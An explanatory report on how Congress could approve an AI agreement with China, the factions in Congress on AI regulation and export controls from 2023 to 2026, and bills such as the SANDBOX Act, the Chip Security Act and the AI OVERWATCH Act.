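# Congressional factions on AI regulation, competition with China and international AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

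## How Congress could approve an AI agreement with China

Members of Congress have argued in earnest since 2023 about how far the federal government should regulate AI companies, how to compete with China, and whether the United States should accept international limits on AI. Both parties are divided on these questions, and legislation has come slowly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 neither party had united behind a plan and no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

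The same lawmakers would consider an AI agreement with China, but under different voting rules. The legal form the president chose would determine how many of their votes the agreement needed and which of them could block it.

### The three legal routes

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide from the office that supplies Congress with legal and policy analysis, uses "international agreement" for any agreement that binds the United States under international law. "Binding agreement" has the same meaning here. If the United States breaks one, it violates an obligation to the other party. Governments also make non-binding commitments, such as the Helsinki Accords, which 35 countries signed in 1975. The accords had considerable political weight but created no legal duties. The State Department presumes that an agreement is binding unless its text or other clear evidence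 indicates otherwise. A joint statement after a summit, or a promise to keep talking, would normally be non-binding, and Congress would have no vote on it.

International lawyers call every binding agreement a "treaty," but in American law the word covers only agreements made by the first of the three routes, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

The president's officials negotiate and sign the treaty, and the president submits it to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can choose not to act on it. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die when a two-year Congress ends. If the committee has not reported it to the full Senate by then, it stays with the committee in the next Congress (Palmer 2009, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*). If the committee has reported it but the full Senate has not finished with it, it returns to the committee,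 which must report it again. An AI treaty could therefore remain pending for a very long time. Senate precedents published by the government's printing office (GPO) show that in the mid-twentieth century the Senate cleared out unfinished treaties dating back as far as 1910.

Once a treaty reaches the Senate floor, opponents can delay it by prolonging debate. Ending debate requires a cloture vote, which normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms in its latest treaty guide that the cloture rule covers treaties and limits consideration after cloture to 30 hours. The final vote is harder to win because it requires two thirds of the senators present and voting. That means 67 if everyone votes, so 34 opponents can defeat a treaty. If absences reduce the number voting to 90, 60 votes are enough. For a treaty with enough support to pass, prolonged debate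 therefore seldom does more than use up floor time.

Opponents who cannot find 34 votes can still try to defeat a treaty by attaching conditions that China would reject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, amendments and reservations need only a simple majority. A reservation changes U.S. obligations under the treaty, and Mulligan notes that the president cannot ratify without accepting the Senate's conditions and that the other party must also accept reservations. If 51 senators attached a demand for intrusive verification (the means by which each party checks that the other keeps the agreement), China could refuse it, and the treaty would fail even if no senator voted against it on the final roll call. Some of the 67 supporters might well vote for such a demand as a condition of their support.

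The second route is a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves by ordinary legislation. Congress can approve an agreement after the president signs it, as it did in 2020 with the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. It can also authorise agreements in advance, as it did in the 2018 CLOUD Act for data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. Either way, the bill needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature.

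In practice, a bill approving an agreement needs 60 votes in the Senate, because opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. To end either filibuster, sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, and three fifths of all senators, not just those present, must vote for it. That vote usually comes on the second day of session after the motion. Trade deals have usually avoided filibusters because special statutory rules limit debate on them and forbid amendments. An AI agreement would have no such protection unless Congress first wrote it into law.

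More people can block a bill than can block a treaty. Committees in both chambers could hold up the bill. Its wording would determine which ones, but a bill that set rules for AI developers would probably go through the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, largely decide what reaches the floor. Johnson would have no part in a treaty vote, but his opposition could stop a bill. In September 2026, he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China," Roll Call reported.

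The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, offers a way around some of these gatekeepers. It is one of the few large bills that Congress passes every year, so members attach other provisions to it. The NDAA for fiscal year 2023 rewrote the rules on how presidents report international agreements to Congress. A later one could include approval of an AI agreement, or a ban on spending to carry one out.

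A congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves by statute, seems to be a lawful substitute for a treaty in most cases, though no court has settled the matter. The Supreme Court has accepted that these agreements are valid but has not ruled on how far they can replace treaties. When opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement on this ground, a federal appeals court declined to decide the question because it considered it political. Scholars also disagree. Mulligan cites Bruce Ackerman and David Golove as arguing that the two forms are full alternatives, and John Yoo as arguing that some subjects, including arms control, require a treaty.

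Arms control is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement with a rival power, and the United States has approved arms control agreements both as treaties and by statute. On 26 May 1972 it concluded two agreements with the Soviet Union. The limits on anti-missile defences went to the Senate as a treaty. Congress passed a statute to approve the interim limits on offensive missiles, which the two governments meant to last five years while they negotiated permanent ones. The Senate later became more protective of its role. When it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as treaties. Federal law is less strict. It lets the president accept such limits through either a treaty or further legislation, but generally not on executive authority alone.

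The third route is an executive agreement that the president concludes alone, without a vote in Congress. Executive agreements can also rest on an earlier treaty, but that would help only if an existing treaty covered the subject. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that over 90 per cent of American international agreements are executive agreements of some kind, although many of those rest on authority from Congress.

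Whether a president could bind the country on AI this way depends on what the agreement limited. A ban on certain autonomous weapons would look very much like a limit on armaments, so the arms control statute would require Congress to approve it. A cap on training frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) is harder to classify, because private companies build these models and the armed forces use them. A president could argue that such a cap is not an arms limit. Opponents would answer that nothing is more militarily significant. I would not expect a court to resolve this quickly, if it agreed to hear the case.

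No committee chair can block an executive agreement in advance, but Congress can weaken one. If the president's own constitutional authority is unclear and Congress has expressly opposed the agreement, the president's power is at what Justice Robert Jackson called its "lowest ebb", and courts might refuse to give the agreement effect. Congress can also withhold money, decline to pass the laws that an agreement needs before American courts can enforce it, or pass a law that conflicts with it. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that Congress may override even a treaty in domestic law, although this leaves the United States in breach of international law. The president can veto a conflicting bill, however, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. Opponents would have a better chance if they put the conflicting provision into a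 bill that the president cannot easily refuse, such as the NDAA.

In 2015 Congress passed a law that required the Obama administration to notify it of any nuclear commitment with Iran, binding or not, so that members could move quickly to disapprove. Under changes in the 2023 NDAA, presidents must also report non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. Instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt, which could include an AI understanding between the U.S. and Chinese militaries.

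An AI treaty with China might preempt, or override, state AI laws in California or New York, and Congress has already fought over such laws. A treaty whose terms courts can apply directly ranks above state law, as a federal statute does. Members who defend state authority would therefore have a reason to read the text closely even if they had no objection to dealing with China. The State Department lists an agreement's intended effect on state laws as a factor in choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement.

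### Counting votes in the 119th Congress

The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Its Senate has 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who sit with the Democrats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* in August 2025 and, a year later, the *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026) from AAHKS, a surgeons' association. The House is more closely divided, and its numbers change as members die, resign and are replaced. The table below uses the count in House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* after two resignations in April 2026: 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two empty seats. That count still includes David Scott, a Georgia Democrat whose death on 22 April the House Press Gallery also recorded. While his seat is empty, the Democratic side needs one more vote from elsewhere than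 the table shows.

| Vote | Needed if all members vote | If every Republican agrees | If the whole Democratic side agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, Senate | 67 of 100 | 14 from the Democratic side | 20 Republicans |
| Statute, Senate (cloture) | 60 of 100 | 7 from the Democratic side | 13 Republicans |
| Statute, House | 217 of 433 | No one, with one vote to spare | 3 others |
| Executive agreement | None | None | None |

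Neither party can approve a treaty or a contested statute without the other. If the whole Democratic caucus votes in favor, a contested statute needs 13 Republican senators and a treaty needs 20. That difference could decide the matter. A president or majority leader might find 13 among members with particular interests in the subject, but 20 is more than a third of the Republican conference. In the House, almost any bipartisan group could supply the votes, and the difficulty is getting the Speaker to schedule a vote. Any agreement that arrives too late for this Congress will go to the one elected in November 2026.

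### How to tell where a member stands

Neither chamber has voted on an AI agreement with China, so we have to infer a member's position on one from their other actions, some of which are better evidence than others.

The best evidence of a member's position is a recorded vote whose outcome was in doubt, because the choice had consequences and was bound to displease someone. A vote on an amendment to remove an AI clause from an 800-page defence bill is strong evidence of the member's view on that clause, while a vote for the whole bill is almost no evidence of it.

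Lopsided votes are weaker evidence of members' views. Once a side has clearly lost, its members often join the winners because they have nothing to gain from standing out. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The total did not measure how many senators disliked the moratorium, but it does show that almost all of them were unwilling to defend it in public at the time.

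Cosponsorship is the next best evidence of a member's position, and it is more informative than a speech because the member endorses a specific text. But it carries little risk, since most bills never reach the floor, and a missing signature doesn't show opposition, since some members avoid signing anything outside their own committees. Letters are weaker evidence, because members usually write them to ask somebody else to act. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to press for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced AI. Their letter adds little to the evidence from the bill itself, but it would be more informative about a senator who had signed it and never backed the bill.

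Remarks come last. Thune told reporters the same week that an AI bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took the "right approach", but nobody outside the talks could read it at the time. Remarks are still useful for learning a member's reasons, and a leader's remarks can be close to a decision, as when Johnson signals that the House will not act before a recess.

All of this evidence is indirect. A member's vote to restrict chip sales to China, or to protect a state law, indicates how they would view an agreement with China only if their reasons also apply to the agreement, and those reasons sometimes point in opposite directions.

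### The bipartisan start of 2023 and 2024

Congress was much less visibly divided at first. In 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They organised three briefings for senators that summer, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate on AI alone. That autumn they held nine "AI Insight Forums", at which more than 150 outside experts discussed subjects from jobs and elections to national security. The first, on 13 September, brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of labour and civil rights organisations. According to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* (2024), more than 70 senators came to at least one forum. That was a large turnout for optional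 events, although attendance indicated curiosity about AI rather than a position on it.

In May 2024 the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. They were more tentative about risk. They encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back those that failed industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, and to decide when the government should require testing before release. They also wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and to estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be.

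China appears in the roadmap as a competitor and as an example of censorship and surveillance to avoid. The senators proposed a framework for deciding when export controls, which legally limit the sale of goods and technology abroad, should apply to powerful AI systems. They also asked whether security mechanisms built into advanced chips were feasible. On international agreements, they said agencies should have the authority to pursue bilateral and multilateral ones on AI with "our allies and international partners". That wording does not rule out an agreement with Beijing, but it is hard to read as a request for one.

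The roadmap was poorly received outside industry. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected the complaints and some praise from companies, including IBM. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Schumer had called innovation "our north star" and left the committees to write laws, hoping some would pass by the end of the year. I think the critics were right that the roadmap required little of anyone, and that this was also why four senators from two parties could sign it.

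The House followed a similar course. In February 2024 Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, set up a task force with twelve members from each party. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its members, listed in Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Michael Cloud of Texas on the right. The task force released its report in December 2024. According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), it focused on enforcing existing laws. Obernolte said that regulators were already doing the job and that Congress needed to give them tools and resources.

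By September 2026 the two co-chairs were promoting different bills, each with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and wanted to preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

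### Five overlapping factions

A faction here is a group of members of Congress who hold similar positions. The factions are an analyst's labels and have no formal membership. Five are useful for following the arguments since 2024.

Deregulatory Republicans want few or no binding federal rules on AI and want federal law to override state rules. China hawks, who come from both parties, care most about keeping advanced technology from China. Safety-minded members worry most about severe harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Progressive tech critics see AI mainly as an issue of corporate power, jobs, energy and public control. Populist conservatives are Republicans who distrust large technology companies and defend families, workers and state authority against them.

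These groups overlap because a member's view on how much to regulate companies does not determine their view on what to sell to China, and neither view determines which danger they consider worst. Hawley shares the populists' suspicion of technology companies, yet his bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department assess advanced systems for risks that include loss of control, a concern of the safety-minded group. Johnson argues against regulation partly because of China. On the day he made that argument, Trahan appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, as did Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

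Obernolte is harder to assign to a faction than any of them. His bill includes the state preemption that deregulatory Republicans have asked for and a duty to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, which is a modest version of what safety-minded members want. Some safety advocates and Democrats object to the preemption, and a Republican who wants no new federal duties on AI companies has reason to object to the publication requirement.

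## Deregulatory Republicans

The deregulatory Republicans include two of the gatekeepers for any AI bill, Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026), about 37 per cent of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress had fallen under that committee's jurisdiction by January 2026, compared with 16 per cent for the next busiest committee.

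### The case against new rules

Cruz draws on the history of the internet, which he argues President Clinton and Congress regulated lightly in the 1990s, while European governments made companies seek approval first. In remarks collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. He credits technology and shale drilling for the gap. At a May 2025 hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said Congress had to choose between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe", according to a transcript on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

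Cruz objects to state AI laws partly because there could be so many of them. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, a September 2025 op-ed, he counted more than a thousand state bills and warned of a patchwork that "only Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate". He also considers these laws redundant, because criminal, contract, child safety and consumer protection law already cover AI. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he told a hearing that month, in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published.

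Cruz argues that delay harms people. He cites British software for diagnosing strokes, which he credits with helping to triple the share of patients who regain functional independence. He says that rigid American rules on electronic medical records keep developers from building similar tools.

Cruz's biggest worry about regulation is that the United States could lose the AI race to China. He expects the winner's values to shape the technology everywhere, so he thinks a Chinese victory would spread surveillance and censorship. He was still arguing this in June 2026, when Townhall (2026) quoted him contrasting a race won by free markets and free speech with one won by a "socialist drive for social control".

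Kraus finds the historical evidence weaker than Cruz suggests. Most of the European Union's major technology rules came after American companies were already dominant, so they cannot explain the whole gap, although Kraus accepts that some earlier rules, such as a 2002 privacy directive, mattered. An antitrust case against Microsoft and a children's privacy law also date from the Clinton years. Kraus cites a 2025 survey for a trade association in which 59 per cent of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products. But 44 per cent of American developers said the same, although the United States had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

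Kraus finds Cruz's complaint about patchworks more convincing. A European company that wants to grow has to deal with 27 national systems wherever the EU has no common rule. That is a good argument for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones, but it doesn't show that the federal standard should be weak.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025 as the first part of a wider AI framework. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product without complying with certain rules, on conditions the government sets. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the bill.

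A company starts by applying to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The bill's text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), requires the company to list each federal rule it wants the government to waive or modify. The company must also explain the benefits of its product, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them.

OSTP then has 14 days to send the application to every agency that enforces one of those rules. Each agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and may ask for 30 more. The agency weighs the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, damage to consumers' property, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. If an agency misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that the agency does not object. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of OSTP, who can overrule the agency within 60 days.

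A waiver takes effect once the company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. The company must tell the public that it is taking part and report any harm to consumers within 72 hours. The waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all. OSTP must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach.

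OSTP can also propose waivers itself, for any company to use. Kraus points out that if an agency rejected such a proposal, OSTP could appeal and then decide its own appeal.

Once a year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend permanently. Congress could act on the list by resolution, under a special procedure that stops committees from holding it up. The bill prevents a filibuster of the Senate motion to take up a resolution, but as introduced, it sets no limit on Senate debate over the resolution itself, so opponents might still be able to filibuster at that stage. Kraus nonetheless describes the procedure as free of filibusters.

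The programme would cover nearly all federal regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress has expressly told agencies to write. Business groups have told OSTP which rules they dislike. Lenders must explain why they refused credit, which is hard to do with an AI model that nobody fully understands, and the Chamber of Commerce wants to relax that requirement. Other groups object to transport rules written for human drivers. The government could not use the programme to waive statutes or state laws, or to take away consumers' existing rights to sue for damages.

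The bill deals with ordinary consumer harm much better than with catastrophe. It defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely" to injure or kill someone or seriously damage their health, so a small chance of a very large disaster might not meet the definition. National security is also not among the risks the bill directs agencies to weigh.

The SANDBOX Act could also complicate an agreement with China, although Cruz did not write it with one in mind. If Congress approved an agreement and left federal agencies to write the detailed rules for AI developers, those rules would apparently be eligible for waivers, which a White House office could grant over an agency's objection. Congress could prevent this by exempting the rules from waivers in the law that approved the agreement.

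### Johnson's case against slowing development

Johnson set out his position on CNN on 13 September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development and other industry leaders agreed. Johnson said the companies were free to slow down if they wished, but he would not have Congress make them. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

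Johnson also doubted that Congress could write good rules. He said that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the systems. Yet Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, also reported that Johnson told NBC he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution".

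Two days later, Johnson told reporters that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But in the same exchange, he said that independent auditors and transparency from developers were needed.

This argument has a gap. If slowing down would make the United States lose its lead, it would do so whether the companies chose to slow or Congress made them. The best defence of Johnson's position is probably that a voluntary slowdown is easier to undo, though he did not make that point. A company could speed up as soon as a Chinese rival drew close, whereas a legal moratorium might last until Congress agreed to end it.

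Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican in the House, defended the same priorities at a festival in Austin later that month. "Zero risk means we lose," he said, according to *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026). Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, called the argument about beating China false. He said much Chinese innovation builds on American models, so China would slow down if the United States did, like a water skier behind a motor boat. The comparison holds only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on new American models. China has its own AI companies, so a slowdown by the United States alone would probably reduce the American lead by some amount, though Hyams and Arrington disagree about how much.

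### The enforcement problem

The main objection to self-regulation is that nobody can enforce it. A company that breaks a promise to slow down faces no penalty, and one that keeps its promise may lose business to a competitor that never made one. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, told colleagues to "Stop with saying the industry can do what it wants", Roll Call reported. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing.

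Cruz responds that enforcement already exists, since judges are applying consumer protection, negligence and contract law to AI, and that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass". That is a reasonable answer for fraud or a defective product, where an injured person can go to court, but a poor one for a disaster that compensation could not repair. Johnson's auditors would help only if someone could make a company submit to an audit and act on a bad result.

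Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, came closer to meeting the objection. He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and then decide what it needed in order to penalize companies that broke them. He suggested that Congress "could codify some of them", accepting that self-regulation would eventually need some legal backing.

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow development, and leading AI executives had signed a safety accord with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these as voluntary measures. Johnson can fairly cite them as evidence that companies will act without a law, but they do not show what would happen if a company found its promise too expensive to keep.

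### Foreign rules and foreign commitments

Cruz made his fullest statement on international AI commitments in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked the Justice Department for records on whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. Federal law requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register. The centre had lobbied in Washington and was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*.

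In the letter, Cruz also accused European governments of trying to regulate inside the United States and the Biden administration of helping them. He cited two agreements the administration had signed in 2024. The first was an April memorandum with Britain on testing AI models, and the second was a Council of Europe treaty, signed in September, that its sponsors called the first global AI treaty. Cruz complained that the administration had acted without explicit direction from Congress. He wrote that it had not given Congress the memorandum or sent the treaty to the Senate.

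Cruz also objected to the substance, regarding much of the talk of AI safety as cover for censorship because European and American officials had listed disinformation among the risks. He warned that if the EU's AI policies came to the United States, the EU's "censorship capabilities" would follow and the country would fall behind China. "We should be doing everything possible to unleash competition with China," he wrote.

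Cruz's comparison with China was selective. He wrote that China was building its own AI systems without putting onerous rules on their development, but Hyams described tight Chinese regulation of how people use AI. Both descriptions could be accurate. If Cruz is right about development, an agreement on how companies develop frontier models could bind China more than its current rules do.

Cruz's 2025 framework also called for countering "Excessive Foreign Regulation of Americans". In July 2026, Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican in the House, again raised foreign influence over AI policy with the Justice Department. In his letter, he discussed the same registration law in connection with groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). Supporters of an agreement with China will probably face similar questions about who funds them.

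### Which agreements they could accept

None of these Republicans has endorsed a binding AI agreement with China, so the judgements below about what they might accept are inferences, except where they are based on a member's own words.

Few members of Congress have said outright that they oppose every new AI statute. Johnson comes close in practice, because he has called for self-regulation and scheduled no vote on AI safety, but he told reporters that "we may need to do something". Arrington spoke of managing risk responsibly. Cruz wants new statutes, but mostly ones that would remove or override existing rules.

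Johnson has left room for promises between the two presidents. Reuters reported that before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Johnson said the leaders needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", but rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. He would therefore probably accept a joint statement, and perhaps an executive agreement that put no new duties on American companies. He would find a cap on training frontier models much harder to accept. His stated objection is to the United States slowing down while China continues, so it would not strictly apply to a limit on both countries unless China cheated. Arrington called United Nations-style governance of AI "disastrous" because he does not trust China, and members who share that view would need convincing verification before they considered a cap.

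Cruz's 2024 letter suggests he would object to an agreement the president concluded alone, at least if it resembled the ones he criticised. Submitting the agreement to the Senate would remove his procedural complaint, but he would probably still oppose a licensing system, an international regulator or any clause on misinformation. A narrow promise by both countries, such as to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, would avoid most of these objections.

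John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Jay Obernolte, the California congressman who sponsors a bill with Lori Trahan, accept a light federal standard. On 14 September, Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). He urged a "light touch" but said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. Thune's draft with Amy Klobuchar would make developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Neither man treated the matter as an emergency, and Obernolte doubted that extra weeks in session would produce a law. By 29 September, the Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

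Thune and Obernolte could most easily accept an agreement that asked the United States and China to do what the two lawmakers' bills would already require of American developers. For example, each government might promise that its companies would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, or that it would warn the other about serious accidents. A limit on model capabilities would go well beyond light-touch regulation. Thune believes the United States is "in a race with China", so he would have to be persuaded that an agreement preserved the American lead.

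In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. An international agreement might avoid this problem, because a president who had negotiated one would presumably sign the bill that approved it. Republicans who follow Trump's lead on AI could then support limits they would have rejected if Democrats had proposed them.

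Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, has a different priority: steady contact with Beijing, which a member can favour while opposing almost every domestic rule. During Xi's visit he praised the two presidents for working "in a constructive manner" and called the relationship "too big to fail", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He noted that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had discussed AI directly with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" on trade.

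Daines would almost certainly welcome regular talks and joint statements on AI. He might also vote for a modest binding agreement, such as a duty to notify the other side of dangerous incidents, if Trump had negotiated it. But his support for talks with Beijing is weak evidence that he would vote for a cap on frontier models. He believes that the United States leads in these models but lags China in putting AI to use, and he said it was "very important that we continue to lead". A cap would restrain the United States where he thinks it is ahead and leave China free to extend its advantage in adoption.

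## China hawks in both parties

China hawks in both parties want Congress to decide which chips and chipmaking machines China can buy. Johnson and Cruz also want to beat China, but by leaving American companies alone. The hawks do not trust the companies to help, because a chipmaker can earn a great deal from Chinese customers.

In the Senate, the most active Republicans among them are Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Banks of Indiana. Schumer, now the minority leader, works with them, as do his fellow Democrats Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey. In the House, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control bills. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the senior Democrat in 2025.

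### The case for denying China chips

The hawks' argument starts from computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and running the model for users afterwards takes more. Nvidia, a California company, designs the leading chips, and the factories that make them depend on equipment from a few suppliers, above all ASML of the Netherlands. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can count and stop, unlike ideas. Hawks therefore see them as the part of AI that the United States can most easily keep from a rival.

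They expect China to put advanced AI to military use. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Banks said that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Moolenaar also worries about repression. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, Moolenaar warned that the Communist Party would use it to strengthen its armed forces and surveillance. He argued that the H200 was far better than anything China could make, so large sales could help China catch up in total computing power.

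The hawks' other complaint is about profits. Warren accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of having "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Unlike most Republican hawks, she also wants strict AI rules at home. But she said that whatever people thought about regulation, she had not met one American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

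Chinese companies have behaved as if they were short of chips. In November 2026, some were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad because they feared Washington would tighten its rules, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). This suggests that they need the capacity, but it is weaker evidence that computing power decides the race, since developers also compete on ideas and on how quickly people adopt their models.

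Nvidia said that H200 licences granted in May 2026 had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). These figures are hard to interpret, because Chinese developers may not have needed the chip, or Beijing may have pressed them to buy Chinese ones.

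Huang has long argued that Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips will buy from Chinese chipmakers instead, and that the money will help those companies improve. Moolenaar answers that China will copy Nvidia's technology and try to drive the company out of the market anyway. If he is right, sales to China give the United States very little lasting influence. But Huang's argument would still be a reason to oppose a ban that China could evade, because Chinese chipmakers would gain a protected market while Chinese AI developers kept using smuggled American chips.

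### How the bills would work

Banks's first attempt, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, would have required chipmakers to give American companies priority for advanced AI chips before exporting them to China. The bill was milder than a ban, since chipmakers could still sell to China once they had met American demand. It also appealed to members who cared more about American start-ups waiting for chips than about the Chinese military.

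Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the United States legally but end up in China. According to a September 2026 Roll Call report, the bill would require a location-tracking mechanism on advanced chips. Exporters would have to notify the government if a chip was diverted from its intended destination or tampered with. One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a server at a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. This could confirm that a chip was still in roughly the right country, but it can't pinpoint an address. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cosponsored the House version.

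The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Mast in the House and Banks in the Senate, would stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation that followed the H200, to China and certain other rival countries. The ban would last at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block an export licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

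Mast modelled this review on the one for foreign arms sales, which suggests that it would be weaker than the ban. To stop an arms sale, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale this way. Under the review, a president who wanted to license chips for China could probably do so even if a majority in Congress objected, though he would have to do it in public.

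The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Ricketts introduced it with Schumer, Kim and Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican. The United States already limits what equipment American companies can sell to China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan follow their own governments' export rules. The bill would direct the Commerce and State departments to try to persuade those governments to adopt matching controls. If the governments refused, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to their companies' equipment.

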